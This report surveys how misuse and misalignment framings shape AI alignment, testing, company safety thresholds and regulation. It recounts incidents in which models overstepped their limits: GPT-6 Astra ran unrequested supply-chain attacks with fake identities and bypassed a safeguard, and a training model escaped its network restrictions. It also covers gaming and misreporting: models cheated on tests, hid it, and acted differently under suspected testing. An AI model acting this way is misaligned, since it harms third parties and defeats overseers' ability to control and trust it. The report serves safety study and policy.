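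Reducing one risk can raise the other, and there is already a small example. Claude's false claims slowed down the spies of GTG-1002, so a more honest model would have served them better.

### Which alignment methods could help the wrong people?

Most large developers train their models on feedback, usually to make them helpful, honest and harmless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Direct preference optimisation omits the second model, and constitutional AI replaces the human raters with a language model.

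Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that training models to be helpful, honest and harmless plausibly raises the risk of misuse. Helpful and honest answers are more useful to someone planning an attack. Training for harmlessness counters this, but jailbreaks exploit conflicts between the three aims, and a small amount of further training can undo the harmlessness training. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" warns that its own methods make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

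They reach the same conclusion about representation engineering. Researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Weakening the patterns for honesty can make a model more deceptive. But the technique requires access to the model's internals, which normally only the developer has. Someone who steals the model gets the same access, and so does everyone if the developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training.

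Robustness research involves less of a trade-off between the two risks. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs, so it could stop jailbreaks without giving anyone a new way to steer the system. But a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see promise in safeguards outside the model.

They measured none of these effects, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative". Their argument is strongest for misuse by developers, who can retrain a model as they like and so don't need a jailbreak. It is weaker for ordinary users, because the training that makes a model useful to them also teaches it to refuse some of their requests.

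Fixing present harms can also conflict with preventing a takeover. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that a model that invents fewer facts would spread less misinformation but would also be more competent. People who fear a takeover worry that a model with a better grasp of its situation could tell when it was being tested and hide what it can do. The size of this effect is an open question, and the paper suggests that researchers measure it.

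### Is alignment still worth having?

The philosopher Inchul Yum argues that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe overall, because it makes AI easier for malicious people to control. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that the effects of this progress should be compared with what would happen without it. For example, Yum counts wider surveillance among the costs of alignment, but better computer vision will make that possible whether or not anyone solves alignment. Yum's list of bad outcomes also leaves out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which alignment is supposed to prevent.

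Suppose that without alignment there is a 10% chance of a takeover catastrophe and a 2% chance of a misuse catastrophe. If alignment cuts the takeover risk to 3% but triples the misuse risk to 6%, the total falls from about 12% to 9%. But if the takeover risk starts at only 3% and alignment cuts it to 1%, the same increase in misuse risk raises the total from about 5% to 7%. Whether alignment reduces the total risk therefore depends on the real figures, which nobody knows.

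Yum thinks that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, as when a virtual assistant gives an unhelpful answer about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini, who helped develop the approach Yum criticises, replies that people who fear a catastrophe are thinking of capable systems that behave in ways nobody intended. The attack on Hugging Face was much closer to that description than Yum's example is and, although it was not a catastrophe, it makes it harder to assume that misaligned systems will merely be incompetent.

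Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not recommend giving up on alignment either. They want papers on new methods to include a short assessment of how malicious people could use those methods.

### Should an AI system follow orders or its own values?

The effect of alignment on misuse also depends on whom the system is aligned with. If it serves one company's managers, they can use it against everyone else, but if it gives weight to the interests of everyone who matters morally, there is no excluded group for it to harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore deny that alignment by definition leads to misuse. They add that alignment comes in degrees, so developers might achieve enough to prevent a takeover without making the system dependable enough to carry out a long criminal plan. Developers might also end up with a system that is obedient enough to commit one catastrophic act on request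 but still likely to seize power.

In practice, this is partly a choice between a system that follows its operator's orders and one whose values let it refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI that aimed to resist misuse would usually succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. Human soldiers can also refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd. Automation removes that check, but such an AGI could restore it.

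The main drawback is that a system able to refuse bad orders may also refuse good ones. AI safety researchers often want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them. If a developer gets a system's values slightly wrong and the system resists changes to them, the result is a misaligned system that is hard to correct. But anyone who can correct a corrigible system can also redirect it to a bad purpose.

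A related choice is whether a system's goals should change when people change their minds. A system with static alignment keeps the goals it was given, which may stop matching what people want. A system with dynamic alignment follows its operators' wishes as they change, even if those wishes become malicious.

Refusal also blocks some legitimate uses, because a model often lacks information about how its output will be used. And someone has to choose the values that determine when it refuses. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that the Virginia congressman John McGuire worried at a round table in April that AI systems might stop American forces from taking lethal action on "moral" grounds. His worry is reasonable if the AI misjudges a lawful order, but its designers would want it to refuse an order to commit a massacre.

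Developers could aim for a system that declines harmful orders but does not resist retraining. This would give some protection against criminal customers while letting the developer fix mistakes. It would do little to stop a developer, or a government controlling one, from retraining the system to remove the refusals, so rules about who may retrain a powerful model matter as much as the values it starts with.

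### Open and closed release

Deciding who gets access to a model raises a similar problem. A developer that keeps its model closed can monitor customers, ban criminals and update the safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and train the safeguards away.

Supporters of openness argue that closed access leaves the most powerful systems with a few companies or governments, and that this concentration of power is itself a danger. Open weights also let independent researchers study safety without a company's permission. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the overall effect is uncertain, but they expect reducing one risk to raise the other in at least some realistic situations.

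Fear of misuse can also lead a company to take greater risks with its own systems. According to *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns*, a company that trusts itself and mainly fears misuse by others has a reason to develop a defensive AGI as fast as possible and release as little as it can. Someone who mainly fears accidents would consider such a race one of the worst options.

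Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran an unreleased model, so keeping that model from the public did not protect the company. But publishing it would not have made OpenAI's tests any safer, and would have given criminals a very persistent hacking agent.

A company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are published, which favours caution with the most dangerous models. This argument is weaker for models that add little to what is already available. Keeping weights closed also does nothing to limit the power of the company that holds them, which is a reason to give outside investigators thorough access even when the public has none.

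Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list such outside assessments among measures that could reduce one risk without raising the other. They also suggest clear liability for harm, checks on customers' identities and less competitive pressure to develop AI quickly. Identity checks, for example, do little to reduce the risk from misaligned agents, but there is no obvious reason they would increase it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore tentatively favour putting more weight on rules and institutions than on narrow technical fixes.

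### Does talk of rogue AI distract from present harms?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave one of the fuller statements of the distraction claim in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023. They argue that making extinction by AI a global priority would divert attention and resources from AI's effects on workers and privacy, from biased decisions, and from misuse by authoritarian governments. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people copy each other's choices about what to worry about. *Nature* made a similar complaint in an editorial that year, calling "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

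Richards and colleagues also think rules written with superintelligence in mind may work badly for other problems. Limits on publishing models make sense if the aim is to stop an AI from escaping human control, but they could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues do not want research on extinction risk to stop, and they concede that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety.

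That concession weakens the argument from finite attention, because a limit on attention does not determine which subject will get less of it. Suppose a parliament spends 2% of its time on AI, all of it on present harms. If alarm about rogue AI raises the total to 4%, with the added time spent on rogue AI, present harms still get 2% and some unrelated subject gets less.

### What the survey experiments found

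Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

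Participants then rated different outcomes. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of tests, and a dash means the paper reports no result.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2024 | 1 February | 21 May | 13 June |
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
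| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, so participants had not ignored them. The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

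This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. But people can give every risk a high mark on a rating scale, whereas a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation, which Richards and colleagues were writing about as well as public opinion.

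### What lawmakers and funders pay attention to

Existential risk has gained attention from governments and donors. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the British government's 2023 summit, a donation of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed but the governor vetoed. The summit gives the distraction claim some support, because three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

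American states seem to have paid little attention to catastrophe. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared the reports of state AI committees with research on how people interact with computers. Only 13% of the reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research papers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports. The comparison is only partly relevant, because people could order most of those attacks without a rogue AI. Still, it suggests that concern about dramatic dangers had not displaced misinformation from the states' agenda.

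*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) studied what members of 33 parliaments say about AI and work. Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what they said about threats. Members are clearly discussing present and near-term worries about work, but a study limited to work cannot show whether they would have said more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction.

There is less evidence on funding. In August 2023, months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. One donor's grants cannot establish a trend, but they are evidence against the idea that money for such work disappeared immediately. It is harder for outsiders to see how companies divide their safety budgets.

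Lawmakers' attention may also depend on who speaks to them. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, finds that participants in a US Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 AI hearings came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. If the hearings neglected some present harms, the choice of participants might explain that better than fear of rogue AI does.

The claim has also become harder to state since the summer of 2026, because agents acting without permission are now a present harm. On 10 August, the office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter asking for open hearings with the heads of AI companies because test models had hacked other organisations. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports growing concern in Congress about developers losing control of their models. These lawmakers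 are responding to real break-ins, but the incidents could still draw attention away from less visible problems, such as a faulty benefits algorithm. To find out, researchers would have to track how much time and money each problem gets before and after such incidents.

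## How do the framings change safety tests and company thresholds?

Testers have to decide what counts as a bad result before they test an AI model. A test for misuse measures how much the model would help someone who means harm. A test for autonomous harm gives the model a task and checks whether it takes steps nobody asked for. A test for careless or unsuitable use has to include the people as well as the model. The same model can do well in one of these tests and badly in another, and a company's rules for adding safeguards depend on which tests it runs.

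### Uplift: does the model help people do harm?

Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI system than with the other tools available to them. Measuring it requires a comparison group, since someone who succeeds with a chatbot's help might also have succeeded with a search engine.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its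 genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help rather than how well the filters worked.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly worse, with a ratio of 0.79, but only nine people succeeded in total, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting people's chances of success to about a quarter or multiplying them by about 2.6.

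Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than they found: 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled data from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

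Mid-2025 models most likely helped novices a little and did not triple their chances of success. For the three core tasks together, the pooled analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, which would raise the 6.6% success rate to about 8.7%, or roughly 21 more successes per 1,000 novices who tried. Whether this increase is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success could do, and the trial measured neither.

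The trial is weaker evidence about newer models, or about trained scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Leading models outperform experts on written biology tests, so a company that relied on those tests alone would probably have overestimated how much novices gained in the laboratory.

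### Capability: what can the model do alone?

In cybersecurity, an agent can do most of the work itself, so testers often test it without a human helper. The security company Irregular gave OpenAI's models a set of long attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and concludes that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

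AISI set a harder test in Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted attack route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. However, no staff were defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

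AISI ordered this attack, so the result doesn't show how often either model would attack unasked. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A beginner who could never have broken in alone would gain a great deal, whereas a professional might only save time. Capability still matters under both framings, because a model that cannot break into a network can't do it for a criminal or on its own.

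### Propensity: how often does the model do it unasked?

Propensity is how often a system takes a given harmful action when it has the chance. In September 2026 AISI published results from a simulated test of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker gets malicious code into software that others rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were outside the exercise's scope.

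People seldom run an agent only once. If a model attacks with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one attack in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Under the conditions of this test, the chance over ten runs is 1 − 0.708^10, or about 97%, for Astra and 1 − 0.937^10, or about 48%, for Sol, despite Sol's much lower rate per run.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. The 29.2% is an average, and it could combine situations in which Astra nearly always attacks with others in which it never does. In the extreme case, ten runs of one situation would either all contain an attack or all contain none, so the chance of at least one attack would still be 29.2%. Agents can also influence each other, as they did on OpenAI's message board and in AISI's runs on the live internet. This influence would affect the number of later attacks more than the chance of a first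 one.

The test conditions make the rates harder to apply elsewhere. AISI tested Astra before its release and switched off the classifiers designed to block such attacks. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have refused, so the reply may account for part of the 29.2%. But Astra occasionally completed an attack even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

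According to AISI, the main limitation is that a model may behave differently after noticing signs of a simulation. It can even behave worse when it suspects a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the rates in tests and real use differed.

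### Why Astra looks safer in OpenAI's own tests

Even the ranking of two models can depend on the test. OpenAI says that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall in its evaluations. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that the share of misaligned outcomes in one of OpenAI's computer-use benchmarks fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that another simulation recorded 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra changed a deployment script to bypass a safeguard.

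These results are consistent with AISI's. OpenAI's overall figures cover many kinds of task, most of which probably give a model little reason to attack anyone. AISI looked for one specific failure, using information from earlier incidents. Astra may well be safer than Sol in most office work and more dangerous in a hacking exercise.

AISI's main figure also mixes propensity with capability, because it counts completed attacks. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but one always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in five. Their rates of completed attacks would be 30% and 6%, close to the real figures for Astra and Sol, even though their propensity is the same. Capability is unlikely to explain the whole difference between Astra and Sol, since AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often.

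Low rates also matter for a widely used model. If people gave Astra a million tasks a day like those in the simulation, and the rate of serious flags stayed the same, there would be about 630 serious flags a day. A small test could not detect a rate that low. Even a model with a true failure rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of doing nothing wrong in 100 independent runs. GPT-5.5's clean record in AISI's test therefore does not prove that it never attacks.

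### Studying people as they use AI

Someone who thinks harm depends mainly on use will want evidence about users, which tests of the model alone can't provide. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) proposed three layers of testing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. Capability evaluation covers the model by itself, human interaction evaluation covers people using it, and systemic impact evaluation covers its effects on society, institutions, the economy and the environment.

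Misinformation, for example, needs to be studied at every layer. Researchers could count a chatbot's false claims, test whether readers believe them, and track whether trust in public media changes. A chatbot that makes few errors might still do badly in the reader test if people trusted it so much that they stopped checking its claims. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among the people who label data for AI, sets out the same layers. It treats capability results as early signs of possible harm, but not as sufficient evidence of it.

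The Hong trial fits the human interaction layer, although its subject is misuse. The models could do well on written tests, but novices struggled to get accurate answers from them about cloning DNA. AISI has also studied more ordinary use. In September 2025 it published a large study of people who use AI to find political information, and in 2026 it analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn what tasks agents perform.

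Such studies are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the trial ended, and developers had released newer models by then. A developer can monitor real use much sooner, and OpenAI does so alongside its fixed tests. But its records describe the model's behavior and seldom include what happened to the person after the conversation.

Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, wants evaluations to measure both a system's behaviour and its impact on people. In Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?*, he also objects to leaving testing to a short list of approved organisations. He would let the public report faults, since they may notice problems no expert thought to test for.

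### Which company thresholds concern misuse?

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they are tested. He thinks the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. The three largest developers' policies cover both risks, as the table shows.

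| Company | Mainly misuse | Mainly autonomy or misalignment | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with making weapons such as biological ones | AI that sharply speeds up AI research; sabotage by a model | Added safeguards; published risk reports |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI that improves itself; cyberattacks that nobody ordered | Safeguards before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level |
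| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | AI research; models that could undermine human control | Extra security; review of a written safety argument |

Misuse thresholds usually describe uplift, meaning how much a model would help someone cause harm. Anthropic, for example, asked whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. That was enough for the company to add filters against such requests and tighten security against theft of the model, without proof that anyone had tried to make a weapon.

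Anthropic's research threshold is harder to assign to either framing because the danger requires neither a criminal nor a disobedient agent. AI would meet the threshold by doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports Anthropic's warning that development could outpace its ability to build and test safety measures. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

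Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, relies heavily on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic has also committed to report on the sabotage risk of every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that version 3 dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The research group GovAI is more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about a company's constraints to promises the company would not keep, but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

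OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list that year because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found that argument unconvincing, though he accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole. However, OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet regulatory obligations, does include harmful manipulation, along with loss of control.

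The 2025 version also said more about misalignment inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this much better than the earlier version's single sentence on alignment, but considers the proposed safeguards inadequate. The framework also allowed competition to weaken it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

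Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It added a misuse threshold for harmful manipulation and expanded its approach to misalignment. Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment*, which mistakenly credits the document to OpenAI, quotes its passage on models that might "interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down their operations". This threshold concerns what a model could do to its own operators, so no test of how much a model helps criminals would show whether it had reached the threshold.

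### Harms below the thresholds

These policies deal with severe harm, and most of the recorded incidents would not reach their thresholds. Anthropic covers many of those incidents in its usage policy, which forbids customers from using its models for fraud, misinformation or inciting violence. A rule like this does not require a capability test, since even a weak model can write a fraudulent letter.

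In April 2025, Anthropic's *Our Approach to Understanding and Addressing AI Harms* also described a broader framework, which covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harms, and harms to people's autonomy. For a model that can operate a computer, Anthropic considers the software and setting in which people would use it. For example, access to banking software could help with fraud, and access to messaging tools with phishing.

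The usage policy binds customers, so it offers little protection when an honest customer's agent causes harm without being asked to. The harm framework is more flexible because it covers an economic loss regardless of who caused it. But a list of impacts is not enough to decide whether to test by recruiting novices, running an agent in a simulation or interviewing users. That choice also requires a guess about how the harm would happen.

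### What changed after the incidents of 2026?

A company can leave many misuse safeguards until just before release, because outsiders cannot misuse a model before then unless they steal it. Autonomous harm can begin as soon as a model has tools, including during the tests meant to measure the danger. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, before OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its Critical level for cybersecurity, so a safeguard that depended on that conclusion would have come too late.

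In August OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the Preparedness Framework and that its new agent monitoring added about 20% computing overhead. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

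When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, it said its safeguards had to cover severe harm from both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model. A single capability threshold therefore now triggers defences against both misuse and autonomous harm. This is sensible, because both involve the same hacking skill. But the threshold doesn't measure a model's propensity to attack, so a less capable model that attacked far more often would stay below it.

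OpenAI has since moved closer to judging conduct as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risk of a particular system. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

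OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September, after a model in training bypassed its network restrictions. By November, the company said that its frontier training environments would have no live internet access and that a central control could stop a model from producing further output within 35 seconds.

Outsiders are getting more evidence too. In September OpenAI began a scheme for disclosing misalignment and described six earlier incidents. In one, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, a model being tested on citing public data could not find the information it needed. It uploaded a file to a hosting service and tried to cite that file as its source. OpenAI has also agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement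 with four firms* says Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this.

Anthropic's changes are harder to attribute to the incidents. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that the company has slowed its new models by six weeks, at least until January, and is moving more than 100 further employees to safety work. Amodei says the delay is not a response to any incident. The company has meanwhile continued its work against misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters. The system was meant to match the combined findings of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses.

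### What would each framing leave untested?

A company that tested only for uplift would have had little chance of discovering Astra's fake identities. In an uplift trial, volunteers pursue a harmful goal and researchers record how far they get. If the model did something nobody had requested, the score might not change.

Tests of conduct, by contrast, can miss harm that depends on what people ask for or do with the output. An image generator that makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate on request has followed its instructions, so it would pass any test that looked only for unrequested acts. A test of conduct could catch a chatbot inventing court cases, but it could not measure how many lawyers would file them without checking.

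Studies of users might find those lawyers, but they can miss victims who never used the product. The developers Astra deceived in the simulation represented such victims. These studies also usually begin after release, but most known incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

Even a company that cares only about misuse needs to watch how its models behave in tests, because cheating can make the results misleading. AISI points out that a model may appear to have solved a difficult task when it has exploited the test environment. In its hacking tests, AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models did not reliably disclose the cheating when asked, so testers would have to monitor their behavior.

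These methods work best for failures that someone has already imagined. AISI could test Astra for supply-chain attacks partly because earlier agents had behaved badly in similar ways. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to find failures that no previous model has shown. OpenAI uses AI agents to search for such failures, and its outside assessors may find some that its own staff missed, but neither the agents nor the assessors can determine how many remain. A threshold based on known tests should therefore leave a margin for error, particularly when the next step is to give a model access to real systems.

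## What should the law regulate, and who is liable?

Companies write their own safety thresholds and can rewrite them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. A law is harder for a company to change, but legislators first have to choose what to regulate, which could be particular uses of AI, the models or the companies that develop them. If harm happens anyway, a court may have to decide who pays, and a company can gain by blaming either the user or the machine.

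### Rules for uses

Matt Perault works on AI policy for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) points out that no single law governs how people build computers, yet someone who uses a computer to commit a crime is still liable. He argues that existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade already cover most harm that people do with AI, so governments should fund their enforcement, for example by training prosecutors. He also argues that rules for development would mostly hurt start-ups, which can't assign dozens of lawyers to compliance.

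Rules for uses are also easier to enforce. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country, but much harder to regulate development at the global frontier, partly because governments cannot easily verify that developers comply. In a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault and two colleagues say that rules for development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete.

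Perault's firm invests in start-ups that would benefit from lighter rules, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. The argument works well for sexual deepfakes and fraud, where there is a culprit to punish. The comparison with hammers is weaker for AI agents, because a hammer does nothing until somebody swings it. If a clinic manager asks an agent to compare storage prices and the agent breaks into a company's database, she hasn't broken any rule about how AI may be used. Governments also regulate how companies make some products, including cars and medicines.

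Dean Ball, who has since worked at the White House and OpenAI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan make a related objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that deception and misalignment arise mainly in training, and that users can rarely detect them. The user may even be the victim, and rules about how to use an AI system properly do little to help someone the system is blackmailing.

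Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that rules for uses are less burdensome. Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. Because the bill also covered smaller decisions leading up to those outcomes, a company might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm determines who sees the advert. But this example shows only that one bill was too broad. They accept that such assessments could be reasonable when a bank or insurer uses AI to decide on a loan or a claim.

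### Rules for models

Rules for models can apply before anyone uses a model, and they put the duty on the developer, who is best placed to find a fault that arose in training. They also suit dangers that are hard to contain once a model is released, which is part of Anderljung and Hazell's case for restricting capabilities.

Legislators then have to say which models the law covers. Most have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that compute correlates strongly with capability and is relatively easy to measure, and that a compute threshold spares small developers because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger, regulators could track who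 was doing so through their demand for chips and energy, and could roughly predict the results.

Developers have since found other ways to improve models. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which improved through reinforcement learning and by using more computing power on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at programming but was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

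Suppose a model with a dangerous skill takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today, and better methods halve this number every year. After three years, developers could train an equally dangerous model with 0.5 × 10^26 operations, half the threshold. Falling computing costs would also let more companies train harmless models above the threshold. A regulator could keep updating the threshold, but it would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

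A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous tendency, such as deceiving its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for such tendencies. Researchers also disagree about how to measure them.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons and a weaker model that has this knowledge. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but together they could be. A foreign government might also steal a secret training method from a careless company and build its own model. A law that covers only the properties of each model would miss both problems.

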